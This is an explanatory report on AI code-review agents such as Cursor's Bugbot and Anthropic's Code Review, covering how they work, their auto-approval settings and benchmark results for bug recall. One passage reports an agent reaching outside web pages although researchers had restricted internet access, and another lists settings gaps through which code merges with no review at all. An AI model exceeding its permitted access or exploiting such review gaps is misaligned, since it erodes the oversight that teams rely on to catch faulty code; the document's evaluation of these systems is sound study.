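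But review becomes a bottleneck only if people insist on it, since teams that saw no value in human review could skip it and have no queue. On this view, Kilpatrick was describing how much developers still want a person to read the code, and more code should mean more work for reviewers, the opposite of what Musk predicted. Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed merges fell on GitHub, which supports this view, but Faros measured a rise among its teams, which favours Musk's forecast.

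## How does an AI code reviewer work?

If people can't read all the code that agents write, AI systems can at least read it first. Bugbot, the AI reviewer from Cursor (which SpaceX now owns), is a useful example because Cursor has described both its first design and the one that replaced it. Most of the public detail comes from Cursor, which sells the product.

### Eight passes and a vote

Suppose the developer at the web shop opens her pull request for the free-shipping fix, this time with a new test and a corrected help page. Bugbot starts automatically. It appears next to the automated tests in GitHub's list of checks and posts its findings as comments, according to the product notes *Cursor BugBot*.

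The first version that Cursor released followed seven fixed steps, according to a passage from the company's blog that a user quoted in the forum thread *Bug bot efficiency*. A language model first read the diff eight times, with its parts in a different random order each time. A model can find a bug on one pass and miss it on the next, and the reading order can affect which bugs it finds. Eight varied passes should therefore find more bugs than one, but they also produce more false alarms and duplicate reports.

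Suppose the eight passes produce three complaints about her change. Three passes report, in different words, that the program will crash if an order has no total. Four flag an explanatory note in the code that still says "over $50". One reports that the rule will fail for orders in euros.

Bugbot groups similar reports, so the three crash warnings become one. It then holds a vote and drops anything that only one pass reported, which removes the claim about euros. Next, it merges each group into a single clear description and discards categories that Cursor doesn't want in reviews, such as compiler warnings and documentation errors, so the outdated note is dropped too. A second model, the validator, checks what is left for false positives. It finds that every order has a total by the time the rule runs, so it rejects the crash warning. Finally, Bugbot removes anything it has already posted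 on the same pull request, so that the developer doesn't get the same comment each time she updates her code. Here nothing is left, so Bugbot reports no bugs.

Cursor calls the vote "majority voting", although by its own description two passes out of eight were enough. A example with made-up numbers shows why such a low threshold can work. If each pass has a 50% chance of spotting a particular bug and a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm, the bug will be reported about 96% of the time and the false alarm about 6% of the time. If one pass were enough, the false alarm would be reported about 34% of the time.

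This calculation assumes that the passes make mistakes independently. If the model misreads the same line in the same way every time, voting won't filter out the mistake, which is a good reason to have a validator as well. These checks cost money, and the forum user, who builds software with language models, wrote that repeated runs and an AI evaluator were too expensive for their own projects and asked whether Cursor's method was as inefficient as it looked.

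### Letting the model investigate

In the imagined review, Bugbot missed the one real problem, the forgotten cart page, because that page isn't in the diff and reshuffling the diff wouldn't add it. Cursor could have supplied more of the surrounding code, but with a fixed process it would have had to decide in advance which code to supply.

Cursor later turned Bugbot into an agent. According to a forum summary of the company's January 2026 blog post, *Building a better Bugbot*, the model now reasons about the diff, calls tools and decides where to investigate further. For the shipping fix, it could search the shop's code for other mentions of free shipping, open the cart page and find the old `>` there. This is much closer to what the colleague did, though he remembered the second copy and the agent has to search for it.

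The redesign also reversed Cursor's instructions to the model. Cursor had previously tried to restrain the model, but now it aggressively encourages the model to investigate anything suspicious, and relies on tools and validation to keep the quality of the reports high. This makes sense because a model that can only read the diff can't check whether a suspected bug is real, so encouraging it to look for more would fill the pull request with guesses. An agent can open the relevant file and drop the suspicion if it is wrong, but an agent told to be cautious might never open the cart page.

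According to the summary, this change brought the biggest improvement of about 40 major experiments. Cursor judged the experiments by an internal benchmark and by the resolution rate, the share of reported problems that developers fix before merging.

Bugbot has also become faster. On 10 June 2026 Cursor announced that an average review took about 90 seconds, down from about five minutes, and cost about 22% less. Reviews found an average of 0.62 bugs each, up from 0.56, according to a copy of the changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026). That average means at least 38% of reviews found no bugs. In *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*, Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) reported that 90% of reviews took under three minutes. They attributed the gains to better training of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, and to improvements in the software around it.

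The extra speed let Cursor move the review earlier. Since June, developers have been able to run Bugbot before sending their code to GitHub. If they then open a pull request with the same diff, Bugbot skips it. By default, Bugbot reviews the whole pull request again after every update, and it sometimes flags code it had previously passed. Developers can instead have it review only the changes since its last review.

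By Cursor's figures, the number of pull requests Bugbot reviews has grown quickly. *Cursor’s BugBot improves vibe debugging* reported that Bugbot reviewed over a million during its trial period, which ended in July 2025. By January 2026 it was reviewing more than two million a month, and in April Cursor put the number at hundreds of thousands a day. Even 200,000 a day would be about six million a month.

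### Learned rules and automatic repairs

Teams can write rules for Bugbot, for example to flag risky changes to a database. Since April 2026 it has also been able to derive rules from how people respond to its reviews. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* describes three sources: reactions to its comments, such as downvotes, replies from developers explaining what was wrong with a comment, and comments by human reviewers about problems Bugbot missed.

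Suppose Bugbot overlooks the cart page again and the colleague points it out. Bugbot could use his comment to draft a rule to check the cart page whenever a change affects shipping. The rule starts as a candidate, which Bugbot evaluates on later pull requests. If evidence for the rule accumulates, Bugbot promotes it and applies it in future reviews. If developers keep responding badly to the results, Bugbot disables the rule. Developers can also edit or delete rules themselves.

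By the time of Zhao's post, rule learning had been turned on in more than 110,000 repositories (the stores that hold a project's code), and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules. Most of those repositories therefore had no learned rule yet.

Downvotes show what developers find useful, which isn't always what is correct. A team that is tired of accurate security warnings could train Bugbot to stop giving them. The method also depends partly on human review. If the colleague stops reading pull requests, he no longer writes the comments from which Bugbot learns what it missed. Arize's *Inside Cursor’s agent factory* reports a 2026 talk in which John Gilhuly, a field engineering director at Cursor, said the company also turns such corrections into test cases for Bugbot. With fewer corrections, Cursor would have fewer of these test cases too.

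After the reviewer finds a bug, the developer still has to fix it. In February 2026 Cursor added Autofix, which starts a coding agent on a separate cloud machine to write and test a fix. The developer normally sees a preview and accepts it with a command, but she can also let Autofix add its changes to her pull request without asking. Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* reports that developers merged over 35% of these changes. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since a developer may prefer to fix a bug her own way. In April Cursor restricted Autofix to findings substantial enough to need a fix and added a button to apply several fixes at once, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*.

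### Automations and the conveyor belt

Bugbot responds to one kind of event, a new or updated pull request. On 5 March 2026 Cursor launched Automations, which can start an agent on a schedule or in response to many other kinds of event. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts Automations for scheduled coding agents* (2026) lists messages in the workplace chat app Slack, new tasks in the project tracker Linear, merged pull requests, alerts from the incident service PagerDuty and signals from a team's own software. In June Cursor added more GitHub triggers, such as a comment on a line of a diff or the end of a test run.

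A developer describes the task in plain language, and Cursor can set up the trigger, instructions and tools. When the trigger event occurs, the agent starts on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud that is isolated from everyone else's. There it can change the code, run the program, open it in a browser and test the result, according to the programme note for Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), a conference talk by two Cursor engineers. It can also keep notes for its next run and record a demonstration for people to watch.

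Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* describes three automations that Cursor runs on its own code. One is a security agent that examines every change to the main version of the code and posts high-risk findings to Slack, without holding up the developers. Another is an incident agent that responds to PagerDuty alerts by searching the logs and recent changes, notifying the engineer on call, and proposing a fix in a pull request.

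The third automation, "agentic codeowners", is the closest to what Musk predicted. It rates the risk of each pull request by how much the change could break, how complex it is and whether it touches infrastructure. If the risk is low, the agent approves the change. Otherwise it assigns human reviewers based on who has worked on that code before. For example, it would probably approve a one-line correction to a help page without anyone reading it, but it should assign a person to review a new payment system. It records its decisions so the team can check them later.

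The coverage quoted Jonas Nelle's remark that humans are not "completely out of the picture" alongside Musk's forecast. The full quotation in TechCrunch shows that Nelle was talking about who starts the work. Engineers had been prompting agents and then watching them, but with Automations, he said, people "aren't always initiating". He added that a person could start any of these tasks by hand, but that starting them automatically changes what models can usefully do. He didn't promise that a person would look at every change before it was merged, and agentic codeowners shows that Cursor didn't intend this. Gilhuly later estimated that 30 to 40% of pull requests in Cursor's "ecosystem" merge without human review, though it isn't clear whether he was including customers.

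### Cursor's products by late 2026

Agents also wrote more of Cursor's own code, producing over 30% of the pull requests the company merged internally in May 2026 and over 60% by September, according to Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements.

On 10 September Cursor launched Projects, in which one coordinating agent plans a large job and hands the parts to other agents. For migrations, such as moving a program to a new framework across hundreds of pull requests, Cursor advises reviewing each pull request closely at the start and less as the fixes hold up. Human review then helps a team decide how far to trust the agents.

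Later that month, Cursor moved the search for exploitable bugs to a new agent called Security Review and left style and quality with Bugbot. Lalkaka explains in *Bots for the last mile* that Security Review reads a change in the context of the whole program and traces a user's input from where it enters to where it ends up. An older scanning tool looks for suspicious patterns, and can miss a permission check that has stopped running after someone reorganised the code.

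Another new agent, Rollouts, monitors a change after the merge. It reads the diff in advance and writes a plan of what to watch. For the web shop, that might be the share of orders that ship free. If that share jumps to 100% once the change is live, Rollouts can alert the developer or open a pull request to undo the change. At launch, it couldn't merge that pull request or roll back the change by itself.

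In October Cursor released the tools it uses to build these agents, so that customers could make their own reviewers. In *Introducing the Agent SDK*, Lalkaka describes a team at Cursor that built one in about a day. That reviewer compares every pull request with lessons the team has recorded, and cites the relevant lesson when a change contradicts it. Customers can also start from a template for an agent that approves changes according to a policy.

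Cursor also gave an AI reviewer the power to block. In November it began letting people in any department build small internal apps by describing them, and publish them to colleagues. The builder may be a salesperson or a lawyer who couldn't review the code. Automated checks, some of them by AI agents, look for security problems such as exposed passwords, and the app can't go live until it passes or an administrator overrides the block.

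### How rival reviewers differ

Anthropic's Code Review also runs several agents in parallel. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), separate verifiers then vote on each finding, and the system ranks the findings that pass by severity. A subtle bug that only one agent noticed can therefore be kept if the verifiers confirm it, whereas Bugbot's first design would have dropped it. Anthropic's team also has a second agent review the diff before the pull request is opened. This agent does not see the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, so it should be less likely to accept the first agent's assumptions.

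CodeRabbit, an independent company, tests other firms' models for use in its reviewer. In *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, Thorelli and Al-Hossami (September 2026) evaluated a new OpenAI model for this purpose and wrote that some of the hardest work in review lies outside the changed lines, as with the cart page. CodeRabbit also orders pull requests by priority for human reviewers, limits each person's list to what they can review in a day, and labels how deep each review should be (*Governance & Control for Agentic Development*). This leaves each person with fewer but harder changes to read.

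GitHub's Copilot code review has the advantage of being part of the site where many teams merge their code. Since 1 September 2026, every Copilot review has assessed whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count towards a merge, but administrators can now let Copilot give an approval that does. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that this option is off by default and can be limited to certain files. The web shop could let Copilot approve changes to the help page but have people approve changes to the checkout code. If the developer adds anything to the pull request after Copilot approves it, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would cancel a colleague's.

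Bugbot and CodeRabbit mainly comment on code changes. Cursor leaves approval to other agents, such as agentic codeowners, while CodeRabbit's customers can set it to request changes and to approve once the author has dealt with its comments. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that PyTorch, a widely used open-source toolkit for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers. PyTorch based this on RADAR, which Meta uses to merge low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and an AI review.

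Anthropic's own team goes further and blocks a merge while any finding from Code Review or a separate security review is unresolved. A classifier model sorts changes by risk, which determines whether each one needs approval from zero, one or two people. On 24 November Anthropic began offering customers a similar arrangement in Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, repair them and, where a team allows it, approve them. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), published on Anthropic's own blog, describes handing over the small jobs that follow a pull request, such as fixing failed tests and responding to a reviewer's comments.

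According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, customers control the approvals with a policy file that specifies how many people must approve a change to each part of the code, and whether Claude may approve it too. A team could require two people for billing code and one for test data. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. A team can first run the policy in "observe mode", which shows the policy's decisions without enforcing them. Even when enforced, the policy blocks a merge only if the team has set GitHub to require the check.

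Anthropic also lists ways a change can avoid review. The author can count as one of the required people, so if a rule requires only one, the change may merge without anyone else looking at it. If the rule requires none, a change written by a bot can merge without a person seeing it. Letting Claude approve changes doesn't start a review, so unless the team also requires one, Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor an AI has reviewed. A gap in the settings would then have eliminated code review, which is literally what Musk forecast.

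## How many bugs do AI reviewers catch?

In October 2026, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University reported that the best AI agent they tested listed 71.9% of known bugs among its top five comments. A model five months older found 47.7%. Other tests from 2026 gave much lower scores. Companies that sell AI reviewers often advertise a figure that doesn't count missed bugs.

### Recall, precision and resolution rate

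Suppose the web shop's developers open 100 pull requests in a month, and these contain 40 bugs. A cautious AI reviewer posts 20 reports, and 16 of them describe real bugs. Its recall, the share of the bugs it finds, is 16 out of 40, or 40%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The developers fix 15 of the 20 reported problems before merging, so its resolution rate is 75%.

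A more thorough AI reviewer reads the same pull requests and posts 60 reports, of which 32 are correct. The developers fix 30 of them.

| | Cautious reviewer | Thorough reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 53% |
| Resolution rate | 75% | 50% |
| Bugs missed | 24 | 8 |

The cautious reviewer has a much higher resolution rate, but it misses three times as many bugs. The resolution rate doesn't depend on how many bugs there were. If the changes had contained 400 bugs instead of 40, the cautious reviewer's resolution rate would still be 75%, but its recall would be 4%.

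*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that pushing a code-review agent to look for more bugs also made it produce more noise, while an agent pushed less hard missed some bugs.

The delivery company DoorDash built an AI reviewer for its own engineers and a test for it called DashBench, which replays 105 old pull requests and gives more weight to serious problems. DoorDash built the test because it decided that it couldn't judge the reviewer by how often engineers accepted its comments. The acceptance rate doesn't account for bugs that the reviewer missed. Engineers also accept or reject comments for reasons such as deadlines, and DoorDash found that they were frequently wrong about which problems were real.

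The most precise setup in DashBench had 92.2% precision but only 18.0% recall. Its resolution rate would probably have been high even though it missed most of the bugs. When Claude Fable 5 investigated leads that another model had flagged, recall rose to 65.2% with little loss of precision, which was 89.2%.

### Cursor's comparison

Cursor advertises Bugbot by its resolution rate. In April 2026, Zhao compared Bugbot with five rivals, using pull requests in public projects. An AI model judged whether developers had dealt with each comment by the time they merged the change.

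| AI reviewer | Resolution rate | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.13% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63.49% | 11,419 |
| CodeRabbit | 48.96% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.69% | 24,336 |
| Codex | 45.07% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 30.93% | 21,031 |

The samples are large, and Bugbot's lead is too big to be chance, but it could reflect differences between the teams, since the products didn't all review the same pull requests. Cursor has also been tuning Bugbot to this measure. Zhao counts problems that developers didn't fix as false positives, but a developer may postpone fixing a real bug to meet a release deadline.

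Most importantly, the table doesn't show how many bugs each product missed. The company Martian tested this by having several AI reviewers read the same 50 pull requests and comparing their comments with a list of known problems. According to CodeAnt AI, a vendor whose own tool came third, Bugbot found 43.8% of the known problems and Copilot found 53.3%, the reverse of their order in Cursor's table. Fifty pull requests are too few to establish that Copilot finds more bugs than Bugbot, but the result makes Cursor's table look like poor evidence that Bugbot finds more.

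Martian also ranks AI reviewers by comparing their comments with the fixes that developers later made. Greptile, which led that ranking on 30 July 2026, reports that the top five reviewers had precision between 65% and 76%, and that each had recall of about 50%.

Vendors' tests of their own products deserve even more suspicion. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* points out that Greptile once reported 82% recall for itself, while its competitor Augment Code measured 45% for it on the same five projects. (DeepSource sells an AI reviewer as well.)

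### How CRBugBench traced its bugs

The 71.9% figure comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). In a "lights-off" software factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with few people or none watching. To find out how close agents are to making this workable, the researchers built CRBugBench, a collection of real bugs that people had found and fixed. The benchmark tests whether an agent can find each bug in the pull request that introduced it.

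The public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 popular open-source projects. For half of them, the researchers searched old review discussions for comments where a person pointed out a bug that the author then fixed before the merge.

The other half are bugs that got through review. To find them, the researchers started from later pull requests that fixed a reported bug. They looked up which pull request had last touched each line that the fix deleted or changed, and blamed the one responsible for the most lines. The original free-shipping bug would be easy to trace, since the fix replaces the line with `>` and the project's history shows who wrote that line.

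The forgotten cart page would be harder to trace if it had got through review. The shipping fix caused that bug by leaving the page unchanged, so the history would point to whoever first wrote the page. Yang and colleagues used an AI model to remove cases where the blamed lines hadn't caused the bug, so bugs of omission like this one are probably scarce in the second half of the test. The researchers also checked 40 bugs from both halves by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have caught.

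Each agent received a copy of the project, the proposed change, and the title and description of the pull request. It could search the project and run code. Nobody told it there was a bug. The agent then listed its findings, most serious first, and three AI judges voted on whether any of the top five described the known bug. The researchers scored 40 reviews themselves and agreed with the judges almost every time.

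An agent got no credit for finding a different bug and no penalty for a false alarm, so CRBugBench measures recall but not precision.

### Better scores, at $3 a review

The table gives the share of bugs that selected models found in their top five comments. All of them ran in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft owns GitHub, but the models come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Caught by people before merge | Found after merge | Average | Cost per review |
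|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 72% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 56% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 48% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44% | $0.13 |

Claude Opus 5 took just under ten minutes per review on average. Each review cost about $3, which is what a person paid $6 an hour would earn by spending half an hour on the same change. Luna achieved about 78% of Opus 5's recall at 21% of the cost.

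The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 took five months, from February to July 2026. It was largest for bugs found after the merge, where recall rose from 36.4% to 64.2%.

The results were worse on private code. Yang and colleagues made 800 more tasks from two codebases at one company, which averaged more than 100,000 source files each, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects. They tested four leading models on these tasks, and performance fell by up to 25.5%.

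Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the diff (22.8%, compared with 46.1% of the public ones), but this accounted for only a fifth of the drop. The models may also have done better on the public projects because they had been trained on them, perhaps including the fixes for some of these bugs. The researchers deleted the later history from each project so that an agent couldn't look up the answer, but this couldn't remove what a model had already learned. The company's private code was certainly not in the training data. The private results are the better guide for a firm wondering whether to stop reviewing its own code.

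### Are agents better than people?

Yang and colleagues also compared agents with human reviewers. People alone caught 50% of the public bugs, the best agent alone caught 71.9%, and the two together would have caught 82.1%. The 50% doesn't measure how well people review code, so these figures don't show that the agent is the better reviewer.

The researchers chose 500 bugs that people had caught before the merge and 500 that people found only afterwards. By definition, people caught all of the first group in time and none of the second, which makes 50%. If the agent had helped, it would have added 64.2% of the second group:

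(100% + 64.2%) ÷ 2 = 82.1%

If the test had contained 800 bugs from the first group and 200 from the second, people would have scored 80%, and people and the agent together would have scored 92.8%. Yang and colleagues say they found similar numbers of both kinds while building the test, but that the proportions would differ in projects with more or less thorough review.

The scores for the separate halves are more informative. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that these projects had let through, which is a strong reason to use an AI reviewer. Some of the changes may have received little human review, so careful human reviewers had not necessarily overlooked all of those bugs.

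The agent also missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. If the projects had relied on the agent's top five comments instead of human review, the missed bugs would have been merged unless a test or something else had stopped them. This is the comparison's strongest evidence against Musk's forecast.

The 82.1% is also a slightly optimistic estimate of how well people and agents would work together, because it holds only if the developer always recognises the correct finding among the agent's comments and acts on it.

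CRBugBench includes only bugs that a person eventually found. An agent that reported a bug nobody had noticed would get no credit, and neither people nor agents lose points for bugs that everyone missed. The share of all bugs that each catches is therefore unknown. Agents might do better on bugs that people tend to overlook, or the undiscovered bugs might be the hardest for anyone to find.

### Where agents fail

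Yang and colleagues studied what makes a bug hard to find using a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files, such as program code, tests and settings. They did much better when the bug was visible in the diff. An agent with a 50% chance of finding a bug that required looking outside the diff would have had about a 72% chance of finding a similar bug visible in it.

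Agents also had about half the odds of spotting a bug when the change they were reviewing was itself a bug fix. The researchers suggest that agents reviewing a fix mainly check whether it works, and check less for what else it might break. The web shop's change would be hard on both counts, because it was a bug fix and its one real problem lay outside the diff.

Human reviewers seemed to be better than the agents at catching code that would be hard to maintain, with 2.7 times the odds, and worse at catching severe bugs. The test's design may explain some of this. It counts a problem as caught by people if it came from a review comment, and as missed if it came from a later bug report. Customers don't report that a function is hard to maintain, so nearly all such problems would come from review comments and count as caught by people.

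When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the leading models, agents opened the right file in 95.6% of reviews. They reported some problem in that file in 80.2% of reviews, but reported the actual bug in only 56.2%. For Claude Opus 5, the last two figures were 91.9% and 75%.

Some of the wrong diagnoses came from relying on what the code's author had written. In a task from Selenium, a toolkit for controlling web browsers automatically, a condition was wrong, but a comment beside it and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do. Every model accepted the condition as correct. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 even used a faulty line as its standard for judging the rest of the file.

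This kind of mistake is worrying if AI also writes the code, because a coding agent that has misunderstood its task can write a clear, confident and wrong description of its change. Anthropic keeps the coding agent's conversation from the reviewer, but that wouldn't help much if the pull request contains the same misunderstanding.

Running the code can reveal that a description is wrong, but agents spent only about 8% of their steps doing so. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than OpenAI's models and kept going for longer. Half of its reviews lasted at least 35 steps, against 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task it installed the necessary tools and built the program to prove that a file was missing from the finished product. In another it tested a video downloader against web pages from the Internet Archive, which is impressive but a little odd, since the researchers had restricted internet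 access. (They later checked the agents' logs with the help of AI and found no cheating.)

### More agents or a better prompt

Bugbot originally read each diff eight times. Yang and colleagues tested several variations on this idea with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most expensive version, Sol reviewed each change five times and a coordinating agent combined the results. Recall rose by 4.7 points, to about 62%, at 5.55 times the cost. Combining three reviews from Sol gave about 61%, and combining one from each of three different models gave about 60%. The different models apparently added little to one another's reviews, which fits the Selenium case, where they all made the same mistake. The coordinator may also have discarded some correct findings.

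In another version, a lead agent divided the work among helpers. Recall rose by six points on bugs found after the merge but fell by almost four points on bugs people had caught before it.

Changing the instructions worked better. The standard prompt limited the model to reporting important findings. When the researchers asked for a comprehensive list instead, Sol's recall rose by 5.3 points at about the same cost, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose by 5.8 points at a 10% higher cost. The change did not help Opus 5, which already wrote longer lists. Yang and colleagues advise teams to retest their setup whenever the model changes, since a prompt that helps one model may not help the next.

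Luna's recall rose with longer thinking, from about 36% at the lowest setting to 57% at the highest, but the cost rose more than 23-fold.

### Why two other tests gave much lower scores

In CR-Bench-v2, the best AI reviewers found only about a third of the known bugs. In c-CRAB, a test from the National University of Singapore and the software company SonarSource, four AI reviewers together found about 40%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one tool solved 97 of the 234 tasks, but the best single tool, Claude Code, solved 32.1%, and the worst, Codex, solved 20.1%.

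| Test | Best single result | What the reviewer could see | A bug counts as found if |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | 71.9% (Claude Opus 5) | The whole project | One of the top five findings describes it |
| CR-Bench-v2 | 33.7% (GPT-5 mini) | Only the pull request | Any comment describes it |
| c-CRAB | 32.1% (Claude Code) | Varied by tool | A coding agent uses the review to write code that passes a test |

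The age of the models explains much of the gap. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, both from 2025, and two smaller models that anyone can download. On CRBugBench, newer models raised recall by 24 points in five months with the same tasks and software.

The agents that Pereira and colleagues built also couldn't open other files or run code. When OpenAI trained a model for code review, it found that access to the whole project and the ability to run code improved both recall and precision. But these abilities may help little until a model is good enough to use them. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the after-merge bugs in CRBugBench, where it could explore. The comparison is rough, since Pereira and colleagues tried to leave out bugs that a reviewer couldn't infer from the change.

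In CR-Bench-v2, AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judged it by its comments alone would not know that it missed most of them.

The low scores in c-CRAB have more to do with what counts as a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model turn each human reviewer's comment into an automated test. A coding agent then revised the code using only the AI reviewer's comments. The AI reviewer got credit if the revised code passed the test.

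This can fail a reviewer that has found the bug. In one case, a human reviewer noticed that a database field could hold only 200 characters and asked for a field type without that limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. The resulting code failed because the test checked for the field type the human had requested. Most of the tests, 192 of 234, check how the code is written instead of running it, so they can reject a different but reasonable solution.

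People score 100% in c-CRAB because the tools are graded against people's comments. Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand and judged 84% to be useful, though these came from only six pull requests, and they don't conclude that the tools are bad. The tools mostly raised different concerns from people. They commented more on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less on design, documentation and maintainability. Individual tools passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests based on human comments about maintainability. This supports CRBugBench's finding that people are better at spotting such problems, and the bias I described there doesn't apply here.

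### Scores for newer models

CodeRabbit's tests of new models give reason not to rely on any single score. In CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026), the model that led CRBugBench with 71.9% had a recall of 55.2%, below the 61.1% of the mix of models CodeRabbit was already using. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 57% in CRBugBench, reached 69.7% in an earlier CodeRabbit test.

Opus 5 found more of the bugs than Sol in CRBugBench, where it listed about twice as many findings. Sol found more in CodeRabbit's tests, where it wrote 231 comments to Opus 5's 166. The number of comments may explain why the ranking reversed. CodeRabbit also counted Sol's comments before filtering them, so its results for the two models aren't strictly comparable.

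*Fable 5.1 review* (Flores and Vijay, 2026) reports a September test for CodeRabbit of Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model from Anthropic. The model found 64 of 105 known problems (61.0%), one fewer than Fable 5. It posted 166 comments instead of 253, and precision rose from 32.8% to 37.3%, so most of its comments were still not valid. DoorDash's setup with Fable 5 had a precision of 89.2%, so precision depends on the test and the surrounding software at least as much as recall does.

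OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a clearer gain. CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) found that it caught about 4% more bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol and 22% more than Claude Opus 5. These are relative gains, so if Sol had caught 50 bugs, Astra would have caught 52. On harder reviews that required connecting several files, where agents most need to improve, its lead grew to 20% over Sol and 33% over Opus 5. CodeRabbit calls the result early and directional.

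## How useful are AI reviews in real projects?

In a benchmark, an AI reviewer gets credit for a bug if one of its comments describes it. The best agent that Yang and colleagues tested got credit for 71.9% of the bugs. In a real project, the developer still has to read the comment, believe it and change the code. If the warning about the web shop's cart page is the fourth of nine comments, and the first three are about trivia, she may merge without reading that far. Customers would then still see the wrong message, even though the bug would count as found in the benchmark.

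Developers can also trust AI reviews too much. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), one engineer said that an AI comment can look sensible but make no sense, and that people then introduce problems by changing the code to follow it.

### Five misses for every adoption

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared how developers handled comments from human and AI reviewers. The study used 278,790 review conversations from 300 active open-source projects on GitHub, from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation began with a comment on particular lines of a diff.

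On GitHub, a reviewer can put replacement code in a comment, and the author can add it to the pull request directly. Developers adopted 56.5% of these suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. The last two rows of the table follow from those rates.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adoption rate | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Adopted (approximate) | 14,500 | 14,600 |
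| Not adopted (approximate) | 11,200 | 73,400 |

AI reviewers made many more suggestions than human reviewers, but developers adopted about the same number from each. For every AI suggestion they adopted, about five went unused, and someone may still have had to read those.

Each adopted AI suggestion also added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for a person's suggestion. AI suggestions raised cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a piece of code, by an average of 0.044, while people's suggestions lowered it by 0.063. Zhong and colleagues warn that this could make code harder to maintain.

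The amounts are tiny, since a thousand adopted AI suggestions would add only about 240 lines. Some of the growth may also be useful. For example, a check for orders with no total adds a line and a path, but the program may need it. AI reviewers made 33,019 suggestions about defects and people made only 616, so AI suggestions may have added more such checks.

### What else could explain the gap?

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that got a reply but were not adopted, and found that 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code. Another 16.4% were unnecessary or dealt with something the developer had already handled.

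In 24.0% of cases, however, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, and in 11.2% someone said it was fixed but the researchers found no matching change. The AI reviewer may therefore have pointed to a real problem in more than a third of these "failures". A suggestion counted as adopted only if the same line was later changed and ended up closer to the suggested code than to the original. Suppose an AI reviewer proposed replacing `>` with `>=` on the cart page, and the developer instead deleted that copy of the rule and made the page use the main one. The suggestion would count as unadopted, even though it had led to a better fix.

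The gap between AI and human reviewers is smaller on a looser measure, which is whether a related change directly followed the review comment. On human-written code, this happened in 24.5% of conversations when an AI commented and 47.6% when a person did. That is a ratio of about two to one, compared with more than three to one for adoption rates.

Human reviewers also seem choosier about when to write out replacement code. They did so in 20.8% of their conversations, compared with 56.6% for AI reviewers. When people aren't sure what a change is for, they often ask. Questions and other attempts to understand the code made up 31% of their opening comments on human-written code, while over 95% of AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. The 56.5% adoption rate for people's suggestions is therefore probably the rate for the ones they felt most sure about.

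Developers can also usually ignore a bot without consequence, whereas ignoring a colleague is awkward, especially if he has to approve the change. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the first comment. The AI comments were harder to read, scoring about 43 on a 100-point scale of reading ease, compared with around 70 for people's comments. AI comments seem to be more effective when they are specific. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites an analysis of over 22,000 AI comments in which those with concrete code suggestions led to changes significantly more often.

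Developers adopted 53.7% of human reviewers' suggestions about defects but only 16.7% of AI reviewers', so a difference in subject matter doesn't explain much of the gap in adoption. Researchers would have to post the same suggestions under a colleague's name and a bot's to separate the quality of the suggestions from the effect of who made them.

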